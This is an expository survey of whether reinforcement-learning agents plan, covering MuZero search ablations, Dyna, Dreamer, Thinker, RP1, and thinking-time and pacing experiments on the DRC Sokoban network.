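MuZero therefore uses each search both to choose a move and to improve its policy for later. If an engineer deleted the search from a trained MuZero and let the policy prior choose every move, the weights would be the same, but the program would no longer roll a model forward. So whether an agent plans when it acts depends on both its weights and the code that runs them. The next section covers how much the search adds to a trained MuZero.

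MuZero's loss has no term for predicting the next screen or board position. Schrittwieser and colleagues left it out because earlier systems that modelled every pixel, or kept enough information to redraw the screen, used much of their capacity on irrelevant detail. For example, a model that redraws an Atari screen must keep track of decorations that never affect the score. Planning pixel by pixel also takes too much computation in large environments. MuZero's hidden states can represent the situation in any way that supports good predictions of rewards, values and policies.

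This choice saves computation but makes the search harder to inspect. An investigator can print the sequences of actions that MuZero searched, with their predicted rewards and values, but the hidden states may not decode into pictures of future boards. The predicted futures may also break the rules of the game. AlphaZero's simulator ruled out illegal moves everywhere in the tree, whereas MuZero rules them out only at the top. Deeper down, it relies on the policy network having learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in play. The search can even continue past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value.

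### Background planning in Dyna and Dreamer

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the classic example of background planning. In its simplest form, Dyna-Q, the agent keeps the same table of action values as the table agent in the maze. It takes the action with the largest value, with some random exploration. After each real step, it updates the table and stores what happened in a model. It then picks several earlier choices at random, looks up in the model what followed each one, and applies the usual update as though it had made the choice again.

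In the maze, the table agent needed a second trip to the food before its entry for left at the fork rose above 0. A Dyna agent needs only one trip, because it can then use its model to replay the choice in room A and the choice at the fork without moving. With the same step size of 0.5, one round of replay raises the two entries from 2.5 and 0 to 3.75 and 1.875, and a second round raises them to 4.375 and 3.125.

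Background planning can also produce the quick change in behavior that seemed to distinguish the search agent. If the experimenter empties the box and the Dyna agent corrects that line of its model, two rounds of replay lower the entry for left at the fork from 5 to 2.5, which is below the 3 for right. If the agent has time for those rounds before it returns to the fork, it turns right at once. But inspecting the code would show that at the fork it only reads two numbers from a table.

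The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues apply the same idea with neural networks. A Dreamer agent learns a model from recorded experience and uses it to generate imagined experience, on which it trains a policy. In deployment, the policy chooses the actions. Sommer and Schilling (2026) write in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that the Dreamer methods do not plan through the model at inference time, when the trained agent runs. The label "model-based" is therefore misleading in the opposite way from "model-free", since Dreamer is a leading model-based method but its deployed agent contains no programmed search.

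PlaNet, an earlier system from Hafner's group, searches when it acts. Before each move, it samples many sequences of actions and scores them with its learned model. It then draws a new batch close to the best sequences and repeats the process, a procedure called the cross-entropy method (CEM). Dreamer also learns a model of its environment, but it doesn't compare future actions before it moves. Both systems can adapt badly when rewards change, as a later section describes.

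Dreamer's policy network might have learned to search internally, as might any network trained on real or imagined rewards. So reading the code can show that an agent plans when it acts, but it can't rule planning out.

### What Alver and Precup found when they compared the two styles

Alver and Precup compared decision-time and background planning in tasks that call for fast responses. They began with simple, older algorithms. Their decision-time planner tried each action in the model, followed a fixed policy to the end of the episode, repeated this many times, and took the action with the best average return. Their background planner was a version of Dyna-Q that kept updating its table of values until they stopped changing.

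The background planner's policy is always at least as good in the model as the decision-time planner's, because the background planner optimizes fully while the decision-time planner improves only its next action. If the model gives the correct ranking of the two policies, the background planner also does at least as well in the real environment. If the model gives the reverse ranking, the background planner does no better there and may do worse, since it has optimized more fully for the wrong thing. Alver and Precup prove both statements, though the proofs follow almost directly from their definitions.

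Alver and Precup tested this in a small grid where a move goes astray 10% of the time. They gave each planner ten hand-made models, ranging from the most misleading to the most accurate, each with the goal in a different square. The decision-time planner did better with the five most misleading models, and the background planner did better with the other five. When both planners started with a badly wrong model and had to correct it from experience, the decision-time planner did better at first, but the background planner later overtook it. The same thing happened after they moved the goal. These results reflect the depth of planning as well as its timing, because the decision-time planner did not search beyond its first action.

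The modern versions used neural networks and a set of small mazes, some with deadly lava. The decision-time agent ran a tree search of 1, 5 or 15 steps before each move, and its value network learned only from real experience. The background agent's value network learned from real experience, simulated experience or an equal mix of the two.

Decision-time planning now did better in Alver and Precup's learning curves. Longer searches did slightly worse, because the model's errors build up over several steps. Simulated experience did more damage, slowing the background agent's learning. An agent that learned only from simulation could fail to get near the best possible score, especially in the mazes that were harder to model. Alver and Precup count a store of past experience as a kind of model, so they treat even the agent that learned only from real experience as a background planner, though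 it is model-free in the terms used here.

The two agents differed most clearly on unfamiliar maps. Alver and Precup trained both on randomly generated lava fields, then tested them on transposed fields with lower, equal and higher densities of lava. The decision-time agent did significantly better at every density. If its model was still accurate for a few steps, it could search on the new map and improve on what it had learned, whereas the background agent had to rely on its trained values.

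The comparison may understate how well systems like Dreamer perform. Dreamer trains its model for a while before using it to train the policy. Alver and Precup left this phase out so that both agents would start planning at the same time, and they acknowledge that a long enough phase could prevent the harm from bad simulated experience. They also ran the neural-network tests only in small mazes with easily learned solutions. Even so, their results give some reason to expect a decision-time planner to cope better with new layouts.

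### Planners that engineers only partly wrote

Some agents, such as value iteration networks (VINs), fall between a programmed search and an ordinary policy network. Value iteration is a planning method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of the states one step away. A VIN has a convolutional layer that can perform this calculation on a map, and it applies the layer many times before each action. Training adjusts the layer to improve the agent's final choices, without separately training it to predict what happens next, so *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger) classes VINs as model-free.

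The code of a value iteration network (VIN) shows that it repeats a computation suited to planning each time it chooses an action, but not that the trained weights make this computation work as value iteration. The structure also doesn't guarantee good play, since the VIN performed poorly on Sokoban.

Two other designs look similar but are trained in different ways. An Imagination-Augmented Agent (I2A) uses a learned model to simulate taking each available action and then following its current policy for a few steps. It feeds the results to the network that chooses the move. Engineers fixed which futures it simulates, but training determines how it uses the results. MCTSnets instead learn by supervision, imitating moves chosen by an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search.

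Thinker, by Chung and colleagues, gives the learner more freedom. It wraps the environment in a learned model and lets a standard model-free algorithm decide how to use that model. In the main experiments, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps before each real move. At each step, it picks an action to try in the model and chooses whether to go back to the current state afterwards. The program forces it back after five steps because predictions further ahead are less reliable. The agent also receives summaries of what it has tried, including the mean and best predicted returns and the number of visits to each branch.

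Imaginary steps earn no reward, but if looking ahead leads to better real moves, training strengthens the imaginary actions that came before them along with the moves themselves. The agent could learn to use something like MuZero's tree search, to use a different method, or to ignore the model.

In one Sokoban position that Chung and colleagues illustrate, the agent tried four sequences of moves in the model. Their final predicted returns were 6.39, 6.45, 7.56 and 6.01, and the agent followed the third sequence for its next five real moves. It had also learned to go back to the start when an imagined push made the level unsolvable. After 50 million real frames, it solved about 95% of the levels, compared with 57% for the same algorithm without the model and 93% for the DRC. Counting only real frames favors Thinker, because it leaves out the imaginary steps and the computation needed to run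 the model.

A Thinker agent can learn to ignore its model, so the fact that the model runs does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Chung and colleagues varied the number of planning steps at test time and found that planning still significantly improved the trained agent's results. Part of the difference may come from giving the agent fewer planning steps than it had in training, but in the position the paper illustrates, the agent also acted on the futures it had examined.

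*Reinforced Planning* keeps an explicit plan and trains a network to improve it. In Sommer and Schilling's system, RP1, the plan is a list of future actions, which starts as all zeros. The system repeats these steps:

1. It rolls the current plan through a learned model to predict where it leads.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates how far that final state is from the goal.
3. The planner network receives the plan, the critic's estimate, and the gradient, which shows how small changes to each action would alter the estimate. It outputs a revised plan.

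Sommer and Schilling train the planner network to minimize the final plan's estimated distance while keeping the model and the critic fixed. The planner can follow the gradient or depart from it. It never receives the observation or the goal directly, which Sommer and Schilling say forces it to learn a rule for revising plans instead of a direct mapping from situations to actions. "Forces" may be slightly too strong, since the first gradient depends on the situation and a network could learn to use it as a cue to the situation. But the results kept improving with up to eight revisions, which suggests that repeated revision helps.

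In a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a nearby goal, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time with one of the two models that Sommer and Schilling tested. CEM, the method PlaNet uses, succeeded 80.0% of the time with the same model and critic. An arm that did nothing would have succeeded 56% of the time, because some cubes start close enough to the goal. RP1 rolled the model forward 9 times per decision and CEM 9,000 times. RP1 was only about 13 times faster for a single planner, because a graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's plans at once.

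RP1 also learned to exploit mistakes in its model. The model sometimes predicted that a grasp would succeed when the gripper had missed the cube, and the planner produced plans that depended on this error. Sommer and Schilling collected such failures, used them to correct the model and retrained the planner, which raised success to 95.0%. They compared RP1 only with other planners that use a model when acting, so the results don't show whether it would beat a policy like Dreamer's.

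Sommer and Schilling would not group Thinker with RP1. They describe Thinker as a policy that gathers information from imagined futures, because it doesn't keep a plan and revise it. The distinction matters less under Bush and colleagues' conditions, since a Thinker agent tries out sequences of actions, receives their predicted results and acts on them.

The table below sorts the agents by how they were trained and by what they do when they act. For the DRC, the left-hand column records only that the code has no planning procedure. Its place in the right-hand column therefore depends on Bush and colleagues' evidence from inside the network.

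| Training | Acts with no planning procedure in its code | Follows planning steps that engineers laid out | Follows a planning procedure that training shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rewards, without a separate model | Table of action values | VIN, TreeQN, ATreeC | DRC, if Bush and colleagues are right |
| With a learned model | Dyna, Dreamer, MuZero with its search removed | MuZero, PlaNet, I2A | Thinker, RP1 |
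| By imitating a search program's moves | An ordinary policy network trained to copy a planner | | MCTSnets |

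## Switching off the planner in MuZero

MuZero's policy prior is trained to match the results of its search, so after long training the two may agree on most moves, in which case the search adds little. Researchers can measure how much the search adds with an ablation, which means removing the search and choosing moves from the prior alone.

### How to run the ablation

1. Keep the trained weights fixed and record the full agent's score over many episodes, with the number of simulations it uses in deployment.
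2. Run the same weights from the same starting positions without the search, so that the policy prior picks every move. Count the calls to the dynamics function to confirm that there are none.
3. Make both versions choose in the same way. An agent that draws its moves at random from its preferences can score differently from one that always takes its top choice, even if their preferences are identical.
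4. Bring the search back with a few simulations per move, and increase the number until it exceeds the deployed setting.
5. Record how often the search changes the move, because different moves can lead to the same score.

These steps measure how much a trained agent's performance depends on search when it acts. They don't measure how much that performance depends on search during training, when search supplies the prior's targets and determines which positions enter the training data. To separate these two uses, the investigator has to train new agents that each use search for only one of them.

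### Eight tasks and five versions of MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents on eight tasks. Four were single-player games: Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and a simplified maze game called Minipacman. The others were Go on a 9 by 9 board and three simulated control tasks in which the agent had to swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), run (Cheetah) or stand (Humanoid).

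They put all the scores on one scale:

share = (score − score of an untrained agent) / (score of full MuZero − score of an untrained agent)

| Version | Learning targets | Moves during training | Moves at evaluation | Median share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Prior | Prior | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Prior | Prior | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Prior | 66.7% |
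| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Prior | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

The last two rows differ only in how the agent acts after training, so at the median MuZero keeps about 90% of its performance without search. Most of the benefit of search came during training, from better targets and better data. The One-Step agent isn't a fully model-free baseline, since it still uses a model for one step. Its model also learned to predict only one step ahead, while the other agents' models learned to predict five.

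The median hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Full MuZero | Prior acting alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
| 9 by 9 Go | 72% of games won | 40% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 97% of levels solved | 85% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |

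Hamrick and colleagues name Acrobot and Go as the only tasks that benefited strongly from search at evaluation. The opponent in Go was Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. Sokoban arguably benefited strongly too. Without search, the agent kept 88.1% of its score there, but the share of levels it left unsolved rose fivefold, from 3% to 15%.

The two training uses of search also mattered in different tasks. In Sokoban, the Data agent solved no puzzles, although search chose its moves throughout training. In Acrobot, the Learn agent earned no reward.

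### Deeper search, longer search and new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues next limited how deep the search could go during training, then tested the resulting prior without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go, and hurt in Minipacman. But even in Sokoban and Go, a search only two steps deep produced a reasonable prior. A strong MuZero agent may therefore never have searched far ahead, even in a game that seems to require it.

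They also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go, compared with 10 to 50 in training. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and fell in Minipacman. Across tasks, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below the score at the usual setting.

Errors in the learned model could explain this, so Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the real game simulator. With the simulator, extra simulations added a median of about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator also provided information that the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

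A different planner, breadth-first search, did much worse. It tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and this version ignored the policy prior and took the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, with five simulations, enough to try each of the five actions once, it played far worse than the prior alone, even with the real simulator. The likely cause is that the value network had learned from positions MuZero actually reached, so its estimates were poor for positions that follow unlikely moves. Tree search mostly avoids these positions because the prior guides it toward likelier moves.

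Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. Alver and Precup found a larger benefit on unfamiliar lava fields. Search at decision time can help with a new layout, but it doesn't make up for a prior and a value network that fail there.

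### How accurate MuZero's model is

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the model itself. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward that the model predicts for a sequence of h actions with the reward the environment really gives:

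error = | Σₖ γᵏ r_{t+k} − Σₖ γᵏ r̂_{t+k} |

The sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, r is the real reward and r̂ is the predicted one. Cart Pole, for example, gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Suppose that a sequence of five actions yields three rewards before the pole falls, but the model predicts a reward at all five steps. With the discount of 0.997 that He and colleagues used, the real total is 2.99, the predicted total is 4.97 and the error is 1.98.

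An agent that balances well rarely drops the pole, so its recent data contain few examples of falls. More generally, the model fails on unfamiliar behaviour because it learns from actions that MuZero took, and nothing in training corrects its predictions for actions that MuZero avoids.

The measurements fit this account. Predictions over a few steps were very accurate for MuZero's own behaviour, but the error grew with the length of the sequence, even within the 5 or 10 steps the model was trained on. He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the error. They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar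 Lander, the early models were badly wrong about later, better policies, and searching longer won't find a better policy if the model doesn't assign it a higher value.

He and colleagues tested how well the model alone could support planning by removing the value network from the search and estimating values by random play inside the model. They ran this search once with the policy prior and once with a uniform prior, which gives every action equal probability. With the uniform prior, the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less than the true model did, and the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior and enough simulations, the search beat the prior alone by a limited margin in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout.

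The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search on paths where the model is reliable. He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Under the policy prior, the search stayed closer to actions the prior favoured, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller than under the uniform prior. The drawback is that the search seldom finds anything very different from what the agent already does.

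### Looking at the imagined states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied what MuZero's hidden states represent. They trained a decoder alongside MuZero, a network that turns the hidden states back into pictures, on 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The agents with decoders played about as well as those without, though results varied between games.

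In the board games, the decoded pictures stayed accurate for a few predicted moves but were blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, particularly for small moving objects, and they diverged from the real game once the model predicted beyond the five steps it was trained on. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even before the model had predicted any steps. MuZero may still have represented the ball, because the decoder may have failed to draw it.

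Decoding a Gomoku search tree also revealed impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or White completing a row after Black had already won. These branches did little harm because the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of a game.

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero can play well with a faulty model partly because tree search averages value estimates. Suppose the true value of a branch is 0.6 and four visits return 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Each estimate is off by 0.1 or 0.2, but their mean is 0.6. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 imagined steps reduced the error considerably. In Pong it made no difference, because the estimates were all wrong in the same direction. The error stayed within a narrow range, though, and an equal error on every branch doesn't change which branch looks best.

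Averaging obscures differences between games. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

### Why two studies disagree about the benefit

He et al. report that planning did substantially better than the prior throughout training, while Hamrick et al. describe the benefit of planning at evaluation as small in most tasks. Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree about the size of the benefit.

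The two studies share no task, and Hamrick and colleagues' results range from no benefit in Hero to a threefold benefit in Acrobot. Three other tasks could easily fall at the high end of that range. Normalization also affects the comparison. The plots by He and colleagues show raw returns for each game, whereas Hamrick and colleagues report a median over eight tasks, which can stay high when scores on two of them collapse.

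He and colleagues suggest the stage of training as a possible explanation. Hamrick and colleagues' main scores come from the last tenth of training, when the prior may have converged to the best policy and left the search nothing to add. But He and colleagues also trained for a long time and still saw a gap at the end. The Ms. Pacman agents were probably not close to the best possible play either, given how much they gained from the real simulator. A prior can also stop changing because it has learned everything it can from this particular search.

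The way the agents pick moves may also matter. MuZero raises its visit counts to the power 1/T before drawing a move, where T is the temperature. In Lunar Lander, He and colleagues set T to 0.35. If the search visits two actions in proportions of 65% and 35%, the agent picks the first about 85% of the time. An agent acting from a prior that matches those proportions exactly picks it only 65% of the time, so it will play worse even though the search adds no information. In Hamrick and colleagues' version, the temperature also sharpens the training targets, so acting from the prior alone would hurt performance less. Temperature can't explain the Breakout result, because He and colleagues kept T at 1 there.

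The task is probably the largest factor, with temperature contributing in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Settling this would require running the same agents on both studies' tasks with the same rule for picking moves.

### Ablations of newer agents

The same pattern appears in TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling simulated robots and bodies. Like PlaNet, it samples and refines action sequences, 512 at a time, before each move. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compares this planner with two substitutes on 103 tasks: the policy network that TD-MPC2 already contains, and a small network trained to copy the planner's actions.

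| Group of tasks | Full planner | Built-in policy alone | Network trained to copy the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The planner made almost no difference in Meta-World and a large one in DMControl. The ManiSkill2 figures are too uncertain to interpret, with intervals of around 40 points or more either way. In MyoSuite, removing the planner lowered the score by 22 points, but the copying network recovered 17 of them without planning, so the ablation alone overstates how much the agent depends on planning. Part of the loss comes from TD-MPC2's built-in policy being a weak substitute for the planner, because it is trained to maximize estimated value, not to imitate the planner.

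Goh and colleagues repeated the test with noise, shoves and altered gravity. In DMControl, the built-in policy achieved 63% of the planner's return (390 against 616), down from 68% under normal conditions. An ablation in familiar conditions may therefore understate how much an agent relies on planning when conditions change.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, show why a component should be switched on or off separately in training and evaluation. They gave AlphaZero a hand-written module that pointed its search towards urgent defensive moves, and turned the module on or off in each phase. The search itself ran throughout. In Gomoku, agents that never had the module made the required defence 13.8% of the time. Agents that had it only in training made the defence 26.3% of the time, and agents that had it at evaluation always did, whether or not they had trained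 with it. Comparing only agents that never had the module with agents that always had it would show a gain of 86 points, most of which disappears when the module is removed. The networks were small and weak, but the design would work equally well for a whole planner.

Many published ablations don't separate the effect of search during training from its effect in the finished agent. *PriorZero* (2026), which combines a language model with tree search for text games, reports that disabling the search hurts performance, and attributes this to the better training targets that search provides. That is evidence about learning, but it doesn't show how much the finished agent depends on search. *Slot-MPC* (2026), a robot planner that represents objects separately, reports that planning gives little or no gain over its policy alone in some settings.

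### Three findings to keep apart

A judge should record separately whether the agent has a search procedure, how much of its behaviour depends on that procedure, and how accurate the model is, because none of these determines the others. In Hero, MuZero searched before every move but scored the same with search switched off. Searching with the real simulator, a perfect model, brought no detectable gain either. In Breakout, search improved on the policy prior even though the model was too inaccurate for planning without the value network.

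Any statement of the second finding should also specify the task, the number of simulations, how familiar the situation was, and what chose the moves once the search was removed. For example, MuZero depends on planning in Acrobot but not in Hero.

An agent that scores well without search may still be planning, because the ablation removes only the search that engineers wrote and leaves in place any search that the policy network has learned.

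## Giving a network extra time to think

An agent trained without a model has no separate planner to switch off, but researchers can still change how long its network computes before it has to move. If the network is planning, more time should improve its play. Guez and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on the DRC, the network that most of the later evidence comes from.

### A memory shaped like the board

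The DRC stores its memory in a grid that matches the layout of the level. Ordinary convolutional layers first turn the picture of the level into a grid with 32 numbers per square, which then goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory that it can keep or overwrite, and a ConvLSTM has such a memory at every square. Each ConvLSTM layer stores 32 numbers per square, one for each of its channels.

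Every time a layer runs, it updates each number c in its memory:

c ← f × c + i × u

Here u is the proposed new content, f is the fraction of the old value c to keep, and i is the fraction of the new content to add. If c is 0.8, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and u is −0.4, the new value is 0.52. The layer computes f, i and u from the encoded picture, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. For each square it uses only a 3 by 3 patch of these inputs, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

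A tick is one pass through all the layers. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs three ticks per move. The top layer's output feeds the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network does nine layer computations in sequence for each move. A small conventional network then reads the whole grid and outputs the action probabilities and the value estimate. The memory carries over to the next move.

Each layer passes information one square in every direction, so detailed information can travel about nine squares per move. A route that winds through 20 squares would take three moves to trace this way. The network also has a shortcut that sends the average and maximum of each channel to every square, but these summaries don't record where anything is.

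The DRC's code contains no environment model and no search algorithm. The network takes only the real observation and its own memory as input. It never receives a hypothetical action or returns a predicted state, so any planning must happen within the grid of numbers it computes.

Guez and colleagues also tried other ways of arranging nine layer computations. One layer run nine times did worse than DRC(3,3), though it also had somewhat fewer weights. Nine layers run once learned more slowly on the unfiltered levels but finished with a similar score. When trained on medium levels, the nine-layer version solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). So repeated ticks are not essential to strong play, although even the nine-layer version can continue a computation from one move to the next.

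### The behavioural tests of 2019

Guez and colleagues first looked at success on new unfiltered levels. DRC(3,3) solved 99%, more than the ResNet and the other networks compared earlier. I2A, the agent that feeds simulated futures to its policy, solved 84%. I2A's designers had reported 90%, but they generated new levels throughout training and trained the model beforehand.

Guez and colleagues next trained new copies of DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on limited sets of 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. They then compared each network's success on its training levels with its success on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). The larger network generalized better, although larger networks are often expected to memorize more. It also generalized better when both networks learned by imitating an expert, which suggests that the advantage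 comes partly from the architecture and not only from exploration during reinforcement learning.

On levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. I2A had a reported loss of 34% in an earlier test of the same kind.

These results fit a planner, but they also fit a network with better heuristics. DRC(3,3) has more weights than DRC(1,1) and does about three times as much computation per move, so the comparisons don't isolate planning. The thinking-time test comes closer because it uses the same weights throughout:

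1. Take a trained network, freeze its weights, and record how many unfamiliar levels it solves.
2. Restart the same levels. For the first k steps, replace the network's chosen action with one that does nothing, while the network keeps receiving the picture and updating its memory.
3. Let the network play normally from there, and record its success for several values of k.

Guez and colleagues tested five networks, all trained on unfiltered levels, on the same 5,000 medium levels with up to ten idle steps. Ten steps give DRC(3,3) 30 extra ticks. The DRCs solved about 5% more levels, while a plain LSTM, which has memory but no board-shaped grid, did not improve. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy that it refines through a series of identical steps.

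### When the extra time helps

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps. Six idle steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7%, but success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. DRC(1,1) also benefited from idle steps.

Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, less than 4% of the total. On hard levels it grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then held steady, but on medium levels it slowly shrank. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) also describes an effect that emerges early and fades only on easier levels. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learns to decide for itself when to take extra time. If so, the network may still be planning even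 as the benefit from forced idling shrinks.

Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a conventional search program, to find the shortest solutions to the levels. These solutions tended to be longer for levels that needed more idle steps, but the number of idle steps had little relation to the number of positions A* had to examine. The DRC's computation may be iterative without resembling A* search.

The added time seems to prevent greedy moves. On levels that the network solved only with six idle steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. With the added time, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. In one level, without extra time, the network blocked the second box while pushing the first towards its target. With six idle steps, it got the first box onto its target in time and left room for the second.

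More time can also make play worse. In another medium level, the network still succeeded but took a longer route when given extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to levels of other sizes. On one of these, it succeeded with up to 16 idle steps but failed with 32 or more.

### Pacing

A DRC sometimes takes extra time on its own by walking in a cycle back to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They counted 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps.

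Pacing lowers the agent's return from solving a level. Taufeeque and colleagues penalized each step by 0.1, ten times the penalty Guez and colleagues used, and the discount of 0.97 shrinks delayed rewards. If solving a level earns 10 and we ignore the small rewards for placing boxes, then at the start, solving it in 30 moves is worth about 2.0, solving it in 36 is worth about 1.1, and failing for all 120 steps is worth about −3.2. Six steps of pacing are therefore worthwhile only if they multiply the chance of success by at least about 1.2, for example by raising it from 60% to 72% or from 20% to 24%.

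A perfect agent would never pace to gain time to think. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) proves this for agents that can take "thought actions", which change their internal state but not the environment. Thinking for k steps discounts the value of what follows by a factor of γᵏ, so an optimal policy would take the eventual action immediately. The proof assumes no limit on what a policy can compute in one step. But a DRC gets only nine layer computations per move, so its first choice may be bad, and delaying can then lead to a higher return despite the discounting.

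Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the cycles give the network time to think. When they forced six idle steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced cycles the network was about to begin with the same number of idle steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels. The walking was apparently unnecessary in those cases. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of cycles disappeared when the network first had as many thinking steps as the cycle would have lasted.

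A further experiment used new networks trained with an idle action, which the original DRC lacked. The penalty was 0.1 for each move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for idling. The lower the idling penalty, the more the networks idled, but the total time they spent idling or walking in cycles stayed roughly constant. This is strong evidence that training favours the delay, because the networks learned to replace walking with a lower-penalty way to wait. The networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels. Some cycles remained, which may have been accidental.

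Taufeeque and colleagues also used a probe, a method covered in a later section, to read future box moves from the network's activations. The readings improved about 60% faster during cycles than at matched times outside them. They were also worse when cycles began, as one would expect if the network paces when its plan is poor. This left them more room to improve, which makes the difference in speed harder to interpret.

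Taufeeque and colleagues call most cycles "deliberate", but this doesn't necessarily mean that the network recognizes what it is doing. A probe they trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly. Training could have produced these cycles simply by making irreversible pushes less likely while the computation is unfinished. Investigators who count cycles should exclude those that occur after a level has become unsolvable, since the agent then often walks in circles until time runs out.

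### Could the activations just be settling?

A recurrent network starts each level with a memory that doesn't yet reflect the board. Its activations may need a few ticks to reach the range in which the rest of the network works well. Idle steps could then improve play and eliminate pacing even if the network never evaluates future moves.

The LSTM comparison is evidence against a general warm-up effect, because the LSTM also has a memory to fill. But the LSTM was a much weaker player. Even a larger LSTM solved only 74% of the unfiltered levels, so the LSTM given extra time may have lacked the skill to benefit from it on medium levels. A fairer comparison would give extra time to networks that had similar success rates without it.

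The timing of the mistakes is better evidence of planning. Even without idle steps, the DRC took more than six steps on average to place its first box, so it had already run more than 18 ticks. A brief settling period should have ended by then, yet extra time at the start still changed when the agent placed its boxes. The link with solution length is also consistent with planning, but almost any benefit would appear mainly on harder levels, because levels the network already solves can't show an improvement.

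Instead of settling or planning, the network might use successive ticks to map every square that the player can reach, or every square where a box would get stuck. More ticks would make the map more complete, and a fixed rule could then use it to choose better moves. This iterative computation would be useful, but it would not involve forming a sequence of actions.

### A feedforward network that needs no extra time

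The ResNet provides another reason for caution. It has no memory, so holding it still gives it the same picture and produces the same output every time. Yet it plays the unfiltered levels almost as well as the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues tested both networks at four stages of training on unfiltered levels:

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium |
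|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 39.7% | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

After 2 billion steps, the DRC solved 1.4 percentage points more of the unfiltered levels than the ResNet and 17.2 points more of the medium ones, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many weights. Much of the gap on medium levels reflects how quickly the DRC learned, because the gap is smaller when the networks are compared at equal skill. When both solved 95.4% of the unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved slightly more of the medium ones (50.0% to 47.9%), but when both solved 97.9%, the DRC solved more (66.6% to 59.4%). These remaining differences are too inconsistent to show that memory gives the DRC a special advantage on hard puzzles.

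The ResNet's success doesn't show that the game can be played well without planning, either. Taufeeque and colleagues could also read future box moves from its activations, and these readings became more accurate through its early and middle layers. A feedforward network might do in successive layers what a DRC does in successive ticks. The thinking-time test can't detect this, because the ResNet has a fixed number of layers.

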